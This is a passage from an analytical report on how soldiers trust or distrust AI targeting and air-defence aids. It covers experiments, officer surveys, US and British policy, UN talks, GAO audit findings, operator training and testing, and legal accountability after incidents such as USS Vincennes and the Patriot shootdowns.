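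Even the wider gap at high collateral damage could come from ordinary caution. An officer might believe that human analysts identify targets correctly 90% of the time and the AI 85% of the time. If the officer wants to be at least 70% sure before a strike in an empty field, and 88% sure before one that would kill several civilians, the officer would approve the first whether an analyst or the AI proposed it, but the second only if an analyst did. The officer would be wrong only if the AI were in fact as reliable as the analysts.

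Soldiers may have good reasons to believe that it isn't. They can ask an analyst where a report came from and how it might be mistaken, but a system that gives only a recommendation doesn't provide this information. The extra source data in the second experiment may have worked by supplying it, which would mean that people's judgement improved. Or the detail may have made the system look thorough, so that people approved more of its strikes whether or not the data supported them, much as explanations increased unwarranted reliance in Dzindolet's camouflage experiments.

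Planting errors would test whether the explanations are useful. Some of the strikes would come with source data that contradicted the recommendation, such as a phone last used in another city. Useful explanations would raise approval of the sound strikes and lower approval of the flawed ones. If approval of both rose, the explanations would be making people less careful.

The reader's summary also reports that men, political conservatives and people with more vengeful feelings towards the adversary approved more strikes. In a war, an attack on a soldier's country or unit could therefore increase approval of strikes from both sources. Another reader asked whether participants behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. They probably did to some extent, but that alone would not explain why they treated the two sources differently.

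### Australian trainee officers and labelled video

The decisions in the Australian experiment did have right answers. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a test of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. They watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and clicked if they decided to shoot.

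In one set of films, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin towards the team, carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The rules allowed participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. A third of the scenarios had accurate labels like those that AI object-recognition software adds to video, a third had inaccurate labels, and a third had none.

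Participants were about as likely to make the right decision with accurate labels, inaccurate labels or none, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dobos and colleagues think people relied on what they saw rather than on the labels. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have persuaded some to ignore them.

However, participants often misjudged what they saw for themselves. If the published estimates are read as a standard logit model (which converts a score into a probability), they imply that participants who saw the clearer version of the cabin films made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle. When the stranger had a camera, participants were right only about 29% of the time and usually shot someone they should have spared. In the blurrier version, the figure for the camera falls to about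 14%.

An accurate label reading "camera" should have helped in those scenes, so trainees who ignored it gave up that help. But inaccurate labels were just as common, and a trainee who obeyed every label would have gained from the accurate ones and lost from the others. As in the aircraft task, the aid's advice was right only about half the time. On that basis it was reasonable to disregard it, and the warning gave trainees further reason to do so.

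The experiment was also too small to rule out some effect of the labels. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, accurate labels could have raised the 29% to about 38%, or lowered it to about 22%. In the films with the phone and the gun, participants were right about 95% of the time at the higher resolution, so no label could have helped them much. The result is good evidence that these labels did not dominate the trainees' decisions, but much weaker evidence that labels have no influence or that soldiers would ignore software they had used successfully for months.

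### What American officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, studied soldiers' attitudes, not their decisions. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Navy war colleges, from which the armed forces choose their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a war against a major power and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust working with it. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including how accurate the system was, whether a person supervised it and how many civilians it might kill.

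Officers trusted a system more if it gathered intelligence instead of attacking, made few false identifications and had a human supervisor. They also trusted it more if it protected their own forces, spared civilians and complied with international law. Trust fell sharply for systems that attacked autonomously. One officer wanted any strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable for it.

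In November, Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

This finding is the clearest warning of over-reliance in the recent military studies, and it comes from the generation that will use these systems. It is consistent with the West Point result, because a cadet could spot an AI's mistake about an aircraft and still think an error-prone system worth having in a hard battle. Whether the cadet would be wrong to think so depends on the mission and on who suffers from the errors.

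Lushenko points out that his samples don't represent the American armed forces as a whole. A rating on a five-point scale is also a poor guide to behaviour, as Skitka's flight task showed.

### Why soldiers might hesitate in a study and approve quickly in a war

The anonymous Israeli officers who described 20-second approvals could be telling the truth even if all of these experiments are sound, because the experiments removed several of the conditions that would make a person approve a recommendation without much thought.

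In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so a cadet had to abandon an answer already on record to follow a wrong recommendation. An officer reviewing a list of targets starts from the software's answer and has to find a reason to reject it. People who dislike changing their minds would look averse to AI in the first situation and biased towards it in the second. The Israeli experiment is closer to the officer's job in this respect, so its result is harder to dismiss.

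The cadets made ten decisions and the Australians twelve. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could get through 1,800 in a ten-hour shift. Nobody has shown that any officer did, but over even a few hundred decisions, tiredness and habit would have far more effect than in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. People can also become complacent over time with an aid that is usually right, as the earlier laboratory work found, but not with one that is wrong half the time.

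Participants in the aircraft task had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a plane, less than the 20 seconds the officers reportedly spent on a person, but they only had to compare three visible features with a guide. An officer can't check someone's history, contacts and whereabouts in 20 seconds, so the realistic choice is to trust the recommendation or hold up the strike. In the Australian films, 20 seconds was often not enough for trainees to tell a camera from a rifle.

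Orders could outweigh all of this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the Israeli military probably has a threshold for deciding whether a strike is warranted. The imaginary officer believes the AI is right 85% of the time and wants to be 88% sure before risking several civilians' lives. If a commander sets the threshold at 80%, the officer has to approve strikes that he or she would have refused in an experiment. Observers might call the quick approvals automation bias, though the officer trusts the AI no more than before. The NZ Herald quotes an intelligence official as saying that an officer must sign off on the software's recommendations, but that rule doesn't specify how much doubt should stop the officer from signing.

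High stakes can make people more or less willing to act on an AI's information. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to do so when many civilians could die. But in a war, the target may escape or attack someone if an officer delays, and a survey can't reproduce that danger. Fear of it could lead an officer who would hesitate in a survey to approve a strike.

Committing to an answer first may explain part of the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. If so, armed forces could require reviewers to record their own judgement before the software shows its recommendation. This would take longer, and reviewers would sometimes stick to a wrong first answer. Reviewers would also need to be able to judge a target from the intelligence alone, and the Australian trainees' decisions about the camera suggest that armies should test that ability before relying on it.

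## What armed forces now require of training and use

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), the main American rule on automated weapons, requires the armed forces to train operators but not to test whether they can spot a wrong identification. Each military service must certify that it has trained its operators in a weapon's capabilities and in the tactics and rules for using it. It must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's automation can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

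A certificate of this kind proves that training took place but doesn't show whether it worked. The Patriot unit that prepared for the 2006 software test completed its training events and still missed its performance objectives.

### Orders, promises and drafts

The directive requires a stronger check for many autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before it enters service. At the second review, they must verify that tests have shown that the training and console allow operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

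Operator-supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks on bases and crewed ships are exempt from this review. The exemption appears to cover Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, the systems with the longest public record of mistakes. Their operators still need certified training, but the service that runs the training also certifies it, and nobody above the service has to confirm that it works.

The directive applies only to weapons, including those whose own software finds and prioritises targets. It probably does not cover Maven, which recommends targets for other units to attack. A sailor at a Phalanx console must have certified training, but an analyst who reviews hundreds of Maven's recommendations may not need it under this rule. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, which would require a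 new definition, new doctrine and new training.

The Pentagon's directive is due for revision. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest version. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June then ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In July an article in Just Security described the update as pending and said that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to what operators must know.

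Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, a 2024 policy on dependable AI in defence. It covers military AI generally, including software that only advises people. The armed forces and the ministry must follow its first part, a directive. The policy builds on principles from 2022 that require the people concerned to adequately understand an AI system and its output. This duty is broader than the American one, but whoever brings a particular tool into service largely decides how much understanding is adequate.

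The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, or over-reliance on automated systems. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

Drafts in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also included training for users and measures against automation bias. In November 2026, countries continued the talks at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.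 A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and that delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". Even if the experts keep the wording on automation bias, it may become another non-binding recommendation.

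| Document | Force | Demand on training |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US Department of Defense | Certified and periodically reviewed, for weapon systems only |
| JSP 936 | Binding within British defence | People must adequately understand the AI they work with |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Users and approvers should learn a system's limits and resist automation bias |
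| UN instrument | Not yet written, legal force undecided | Drafts have mentioned training and automation bias |

The Political Declaration does not mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Directive 3000.09 comes closer to addressing it by calling for fewer unintended attacks "while meeting mission objectives" and adding that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. A crew that kept its defences off would not meet that standard. But the directive does not require services to measure how often their operators reject correct advice.

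### Faster adoption and a thinly staffed office

American doctrine is moving towards more supervisory control. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting principles without announcing them. The document envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. People currently initiate actions, so for targeting staff this would resemble a change from semi-automatic to automatic mode. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language summary of the same reporting, adds that the doctrine warns against depending too much on AI output without human control.

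The doctrine describes a possible future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that official strategy also leaves decisions with authorised people. But if staff are to monitor AI that acts first, they will need practice at noticing errors nobody has asked them to look for. The laboratory experiments suggest this is a separate skill from checking a recommendation.

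On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. According to the report, the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI as of February. Those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. In January, the defence secretary had called for an "AI first" force and set new timelines for development.

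The Responsible AI Division is supposed to build justified trust in these systems through testing and monitoring, but by February it had filled three of its ten authorised posts. By April the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, and a council meant to help its branches solve shared problems had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports these findings from GAO's report.

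In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said that a recent reorganisation had created an opportunity to move much faster. Officials from the same office told GAO that they were unlikely to fill vacant posts for overseeing the responsible use of AI during the restructuring. They may both be right, in which case the Pentagon is deploying AI faster while leaving most of those oversight posts empty.

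GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four said their system's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Without monitoring, nobody can tell the operators who rely on a system that it has become less accurate. But some of the projects were in early stages, and ten out of 378 is too small a sample to estimate how common these problems are. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which the director of GAO's review distinguished from a formal instruction.

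The services run most operator training themselves, so seven empty posts do not prove that operators are untrained. The vacancies matter more for knowledge that every service needs, such as how to teach people about an AI tool's weaknesses. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the shortage could make it harder to build AI literacy across the force. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that the Pentagon define and identify its AI workforce. That recommendation is still open, with completion expected by the end of March 2027.

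GAO describes the 2022 plan as an effort to speed the adoption of AI by overcoming "uncertainty and hesitancy" about it, which treats low trust as the problem. Hesitancy is a problem if the tool is better than the user thinks, but the experiments with soldiers don't show that this is generally true. A programme for calibrated trust would sometimes have to make people more hesitant.

Much less is public about how Maven's users are trained than about how Patriot crews are. A standard for Maven as specific as the Patriot battalion's training deadlines would state how long the course lasts, which known weaknesses it covers and what share of planted errors a graduate has to catch. Learning to recognise an outdated record in a list of hundreds takes practice, though a briefing can correct a false belief about what the software checks.

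### A test of reliance with 200 identifications

Suppose operators A and B take the same test. Each has to identify 200 tracks as friendly or hostile with an aid that gets 170 right and 30 wrong. The examiners know every correct answer.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 170 | 165 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 30 | 24 | 3 |
| Overall agreement with the aid | 94.5% | 51.5% |
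| Share of wrong recommendations accepted | 80% | 10% |
| Share of right recommendations rejected | 2.9% | 41.2% |
| Operator's accuracy | 85.5% | 63.5% |

Because there are only two possible answers, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the identification right. Operator A therefore gets 165 + 6 = 171 identifications right, and operator B gets 100 + 27 = 127. The aid alone would have got 170 right.

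A accepted four out of five of the aid's errors and got just one more answer in 200 right than the aid would have alone. A supervisor who saw only A's 94.5% agreement with the aid, which is 85% accurate, might still be satisfied, and A's accuracy looks fine too. B caught nearly all of the aid's errors but also rejected 70 correct identifications. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the army would get better results from the aid alone than from B.

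The obvious lesson would be to tell A to be more sceptical, but it is probably wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical model of such decisions, separates how well people tell good advice from bad from how readily they accept advice. It measures the first as

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed),

where z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A scores 1.89 − 0.84 = 1.05, and B scores 0.22 + 1.28 = 1.50. So B is the better judge of the aid's advice but demands far too much evidence before accepting it. If B kept the same skill and accepted advice as readily as the aid's record warrants, the model puts B's accuracy at about 88%, higher than either A's or the aid's.

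If A changed only the willingness to accept advice, A could reach about 85.7% at most, hardly better than now. A needs more skill at identifying aircraft, or better information to check the aid against. A lecture on automation bias would mostly teach A to reject more good advice along with the bad.

Even at 88%, B would accept about two-thirds of the aid's errors, because the aid is usually right and some of its mistakes look convincing. An examiner therefore can't set one pass mark for every job. If the aid's errors would lead crews to fire on friendly aircraft, and missing an attacker would do less damage, operators should accept fewer of those errors, even if their overall accuracy falls.

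The test also measures over-reliance imprecisely, because only 30 of its 200 cases involve wrong advice. The 95% confidence interval for A's 80% acceptance of wrong advice runs from about 63% to 90%. The interval for B's rejection of right advice, which rests on 170 cases, runs from 34% to 49%. To measure an acceptance rate near 80% to within five percentage points, examiners would need about 246 wrong recommendations, or 1,640 identifications at this error rate. At 30 seconds each, these would take nearly 14 hours, compared with 100 minutes for the original 200. Examiners could pool several operators' results to judge a course, but not to certify one person.

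In some cases, operators should also record their own answer before seeing the aid's. This would have shown whether A misidentified most of the 24 tracks independently, through poor recognition, or identified them correctly and then switched, out of deference to the aid. The West Point study lacked a similar breakdown, so it could not distinguish distrust from agreement. In other cases, the aid should give no recommendation, to test for omission errors.

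### Errors on purpose, and again after an update

Regular training can include the same kind of planted errors. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it comes from students. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, practice with an aid that missed faults protected people against a later miss far better than a warning did. But people mostly learned to doubt the function they had seen fail, so trainers would have to plant missed threats as well as false ones. Reichenbach and colleagues' results also do not settle whether the benefit lasts even two hours, so one session a year looks inadequate.

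Planting errors in training takes up instructors' time, because they must write new errors before crews learn to recognise the old ones. It can also give crews a false idea of how often the aid is wrong. If half of the recommendations in a simulator are wrong, operators may reject good advice in the field, much as a crew that has trained only on hostile tracks may be too ready to fire. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling the crew how reliable the aid is expected to be where they will deploy, and by including long runs in which it is right.

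Armed forces could also plant errors during real work, as airport security agencies already do by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. This would measure alertness on a dull shift much better than an exercise can. But unlike a fake weapon in an X-ray, a planted target could get someone killed if the software failed to remove it before it reached a gun crew. Planted errors are therefore best kept for reviews that finish long before anyone can fire.

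After a software update, an operator's habits may no longer suit the aid. Suppose an update raises the aid's accuracy from 85% to 95%, and both operators still accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. A's accuracy rises to 93% and B's falls from 63.5% to about 60%, both below the aid's own 95%. B's accuracy falls because B rejects the same share of good advice and now receives more of it.

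The Department of Defense directive requires testers to check that a change to a weapon's software has not degraded its critical safety features, but it does not expressly require the services to retest operators. The services must review training periodically, but a review every year or two would miss many updates. Palantir's new function for flagging inconsistent intelligence, for example, calls for a retest because staff may check less once they know that the software is checking.

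A memo that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same anti-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids wasted effort and delays that leave crews with no defence while they wait for paperwork. The memo also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay, and it counts delivery of a system as a success only if people have the training to use it safely. Someone must still decide whether a change is "material" when an update leaves the hardware alone but alters which aircraft the software misidentifies, which certainly matters to the operator.

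If the software were updated monthly, retesting everyone with the 100-minute test after each update would take 20 hours a year per operator, or 20,000 hours for a thousand operators. A faster method is to run the old and new software on the same few thousand recorded cases and retest operators only when the answers differ enough to affect how they should use the aid. An armed force could retest a small sample of crews first. The comparison requires recorded cases with known answers, which the force may lack for a new enemy or region.

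### What the console shows and what it records

The strongest case for clear mode displays is the Patriot shootdown of 2 April 2003, when the tactical director apparently didn't realise that the batteries were in automatic mode. He was in a command post miles away, so a light in Echo Battery's control station would not have been enough. The mode has to appear next to the launchers' status wherever someone can give an order that depends on it.

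The USS Gettysburg incident shows that operators also need to know which sensors are working. When the IFF system can't receive replies, "no reply" and "IFF not working" should look different on the screen. The directive requires transparent feedback on system status, which supports both changes. They need software work, testing and space on an already busy display, and operators soon stop noticing a warning that is always on. Trainers can check whether a display works by stopping an exercise without notice and asking everyone which mode the system is in.

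Logs help explain mistakes afterwards, as the Aegis tapes did for USS Vincennes. A log for everyday use should record each recommendation, the operator's response, the time taken and any change of mode. It should include accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because operator A's main problem would hardly appear in a list of overrides alone.

A record of switch-offs should include who authorised each one and why. A commander can then distinguish a crew that silenced a nuisance alarm from one that turned off automatic fire to protect a returning aircraft. Two different accounts of the INS Hanit case survive partly because no such record is public.

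Storing the data is probably easier than finding out whether the operator or the software was right. Reviewers cannot judge an override until they know what the target was, and in combat that may take weeks or never happen. Logging can also change how operators behave. If they expect blame for every override that turns out badly, they have a reason to accept whatever the software recommends, which is the safe career choice that Hay describes. Reviewers should therefore check samples of accepted recommendations as closely as rejected ones.

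Operators also need a way to report faults, but the false missile tracks of 2003 suggest that reporting alone is not enough. An officer reported the tracks daily, yet Patriot crews still had no way to rehearse for them. Someone has to compare reports from different units, warn other units quickly and tell crews what to do until the fault is repaired.

That episode can't show how many errors a better reporting system would prevent. Such a system would need analysts on call during operations, and many reports would turn out to be misunderstandings or one-off glitches. Warning every unit about every report would teach people to ignore the warnings, so analysts would have to pass on the serious reports quickly and hold back the rest. Secrecy makes this harder, because an enemy could also use a list of an air defence system's weaknesses.

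### Limits on how much one person approves

None of this helps an operator who has no time to look. Laboratory evidence that workload affects reliance is strong, but it does not show how many targets per hour an operator can handle. An armed force would have to find that limit by testing its own staff with planted errors at increasing speed until they start to miss more of them.

The staffing needed is easier to estimate. If a final approver needs ten minutes per target, one post staffed around the clock can handle 144 targets a day. A campaign with 1,000 targets a day would need seven such posts, and at least 14 people on 12-hour shifts before allowing for days off, or it would have to attack fewer targets. Either is a real military disadvantage, especially early in a war when the enemy is most exposed, but the staff required are few compared with the number that software such as Maven is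 supposed to save.

Air defence crews can't cap their workload this way, because the attacker decides how many missiles arrive. Their commanders can instead set a threshold in advance. A person approves every shot until the attack exceeds that threshold, when the battery switches to automatic mode within a zone that friendly aircraft have orders to avoid. The battery returns to semi-automatic mode when the attack ends. Friendly pilots lose the use of that airspace, and crews have to practise switching in both directions, because a crew that forgets to switch back exposes the next returning aircraft to automatic fire.

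## Who answers when an operator trusted or ignored the machine

Armed forces have mostly handled such cases through their own disciplinary systems, with little involvement from the courts. The US Navy ended the careers of two officers of USS Stark, which never fired at the jet that attacked it in 1987. The Pentagon disciplined nobody on USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

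### Reprimands, retirements and cleared crews

Rear Admiral Sharp's board recommended courts-martial for Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, and his tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief. Both faced charges of dereliction of duty over the ship's readiness. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, instead held an "admiral's mast", a hearing at which a senior officer can punish without a trial. He did so partly because the attack was unexpected, both men had been heroic in saving the ship, and a long trial would add to the families' grief. The Los Angeles Times reported that both men accepted accountability in writing. Brindel retired one rank lower, which cost him about $100,000 in pension over his expected lifetime, and Moncrief resigned without a pension.

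The ship's second-in-command received a letter of admonition and lost his post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*. He had stood in the combat information centre for about five minutes before the attack without finding out what was happening.

Brindel complained that the investigation "didn't go high enough". He pointed to a full-power engine run that night, training that he said the Atlantic Fleet allowed in the Gulf and the Pacific Fleet did not. The US Navy report confirms that the ship began building to full power at 20:24, 45 minutes before the missiles hit. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, wrote that the report rightly concentrated on Stark and that others were examining the chain of command separately. The released copy of the report contains no legible finding against anyone above the ship in the chain of command.

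The Vincennes investigators recommended a letter of censure for Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who had passed on reports of a descending aircraft without checking them. The letter would not have gone into his personnel file, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped it anyway, saying that after so much publicity "there is no such thing as a non-punitive letter", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Pentagon officials told the paper that the board had also considered and rejected action against officers as senior as the admiral commanding the Gulf task force (*1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster*).

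After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias for deciding that the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. He argued that the crews in both Patriot shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders had encouraged.

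The timing supports Hawley, because the director apparently had only seconds to abort. But he had given the order that readied the launchers. If he had learned how the firing modes worked and then forgotten, the training is a weaker excuse. It is unclear whether the Army ever issued the reprimand. US Central Command had cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado.

The Israeli press reported that some officers were disciplined over the INS Hanit incident. Outsiders haven't seen the full inquiry, so they can't link any penalty to either account of who left the ship's defences off.

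Investigators held USS Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, responsible for firing on two friendly jets in 2024. He left command five weeks later, and officials said this was on schedule, according to Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025). The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) says he was "relieved," but it uses the word for an ordinary handover, not a dismissal. The Navy may have punished him in some other way, but it blacked out the names and penalties in its report. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," a senior officer said, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

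The Gettysburg inquiry also examined commanders above the ship and found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had himself "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The manufacturers were judged favorably. A Navy officer said in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the software fault affecting IFF was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. Another praised the companies for correcting such faults quickly.

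| Incident | Operators and unit commanders | Higher commanders, trainers and manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| USS Stark | Two reprimands and a letter of admonition | Separate review of the chain of command; no legible finding |
| USS Vincennes | One letter of censure, withdrawn | Board reportedly rejected action against an admiral |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Cleared by US Central Command | British inquiry criticised software, training and procedures; no known penalty |
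| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Reprimand recommended, outcome unclear | Criticism of training and design; no known penalty |
| INS Hanit | Press reports of disciplinary measures | Full findings not public |
| USS Gettysburg | Captain held responsible; penalties secret | Fleet commander admitted fault; no known finding against manufacturers |

A captain who compared the two Gulf cases of the 1980s might conclude that firing wrongly is safer for a career than failing to fire. Two cases can't prove that the Navy thinks so, especially as Stark's officers had let the ship's defences lapse, while the captain of Vincennes acted on false reports during a battle. But if penalties are lighter for one error, they will push operators towards it, whatever their instructors say.

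### What the law would ask

Most of these incidents raise no question of a war crime. The law of armed conflict barely covers a crew that mistakenly shoots down its own side's aircraft or fails to defend its own ship. Those are matters for military discipline. In American military law, a person is guilty of dereliction if they knew, or reasonably should have known, of a duty and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through neglect.

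Other tests apply when a mistaken attack kills civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that what is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time. For example, a crew with a minute before impact can check less than a planner with a week.

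Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't choose an AI-enabled method that leaves no time for checks and then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping them. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, not a court ruling. The argument is convincing for planned strikes, where the attacker sets the pace, but much weaker for air defence, where the enemy sets it.

Failing to take precautions breaches the law but is not automatically a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor has to prove that the accused intentionally directed an attack at civilians, or launched one knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An honest belief that the target was military usually defeats the first charge, even if the belief was careless. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as enough for the crime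 of attacking civilians. To convict anyone over the Minab school strike, a prosecutor would have to prove what that person knew.

Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so it does not cover a case where the officer who approved a wrong target made an honest mistake. The commander could still be guilty over their own orders, such as an order to attack everyone on a list they knew was full of civilians.

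A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual meant harm. By July 1987 the US Navy was gathering records for a claim against Iraq over the attack on Stark, and Iraq later paid about $27 million to the families of the dead. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to relatives of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting legal liability. Governments negotiated both sums. Victims whose government is weak, hostile or uninterested may get nothing, because one state can seldom force another into court.

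Suing the manufacturer is harder still, at least in the United States. Since 1988, a company has generally not been liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any danger that the company knew about and the government did not.

Relatives of the airliner's passengers also sued the US government and companies that had worked on Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992 because American law does not allow such suits over combat. AI software may test these rules because, if a company rewrites its product every month, it is less clear that the government approved precise specifications for the version that failed. The Supreme Court has since taken up a case on how far the protection for combat reaches, so the 1992 ruling may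 not settle a future suit.

### Two operators under these tests

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence officer receives 50 names from a decision-support system. Her commander has told her that about one in ten is wrong. She spends 20 seconds on each name and approves them all, and several of the people killed turn out to be civilians.

A prosecutor would struggle to prove that she intended to attack any particular civilian, since each name had a 90% chance of being right. But she would expect five errors in the batch of 50, and if the errors are independent, the chance that every name was right was about 0.5%. She was therefore nearly certain to approve some civilians as targets, without knowing which. The law is unsettled on whether a court should consider each strike separately or the whole batch. The batch argument is stronger against her commander, who knew the same error rate and could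 have changed it, slowed the approvals or ordered better checks.

Whether she took feasible precautions depends on what she could have done. If she could easily have opened a recent photograph and had time to do so, skipping it counts against her. If her orders allowed 20 seconds and the system showed only a name and a score, whoever designed the procedure is mostly responsible for the failure. She could also be guilty of dereliction of duty without being a war criminal, for instance if the procedure required three checks and she did one.

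Suppose a sailor hears 19 false missile alarms in one night and silences the twentieth, which is real. The missile kills his shipmates. He has committed no war crime, because the enemy fired the missile and his error harmed only his own side.

If his captain ordered the alarm off, the decision was the captain's. If the sailor silenced it himself and told nobody, the false alarms explain what he did but don't excuse it, since he could have reported the fault and kept checking. If the missile had hit a city his ship was defending, his country might also have breached its duty to protect its own civilians as far as feasible.

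The same man could face a more serious charge if he worked in a targeting cell. Suppose the software warns that its record of a building, which is now a school, is out of date, and he turns the warnings off because they are delaying the list. He is in a worse legal position than the officer who approved 50 names, because he deliberately removed a check that protected civilians, and a prosecutor could use that as evidence of recklessness. Under-reliance can therefore be the more serious offence, depending on what the warning was for.

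### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the blame they absorb protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, operators had to make sense of confusing information from automated equipment, and public accounts then focused on their mistakes.

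The Patriot tactical director fits her description. He faced a reprimand for failing to correct the system's error within a few seconds, while nobody is known to have faced one for the training or the design of automatic mode.

The Stark and Vincennes cases fit it less well. Stark's captain was in his cabin when the missiles hit, and the equipment was mostly not at fault. Reports describe punishments for three officers but not for the operator who had left the Phalanx console. In the Vincennes case, the Pentagon shielded the crew and blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Rank and politics seem to have mattered at least as much as who was closest to the machine.

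The cases better fit a weaker version of Elish's claim, that penalties rarely reach the people who trained the crew, approved the software or built it. Bode (2025) gives one reason in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*: focusing on the person at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. Bode also warns that this person may be "ornamental", there to give an appearance of control.

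But operators and commanders often have real choices. The crew of USS Sides watched the same airliner as USS Vincennes and judged it no threat. A Patriot unit, Alpha Battery, reportedly checked a false missile track and held fire. The Gettysburg investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting.

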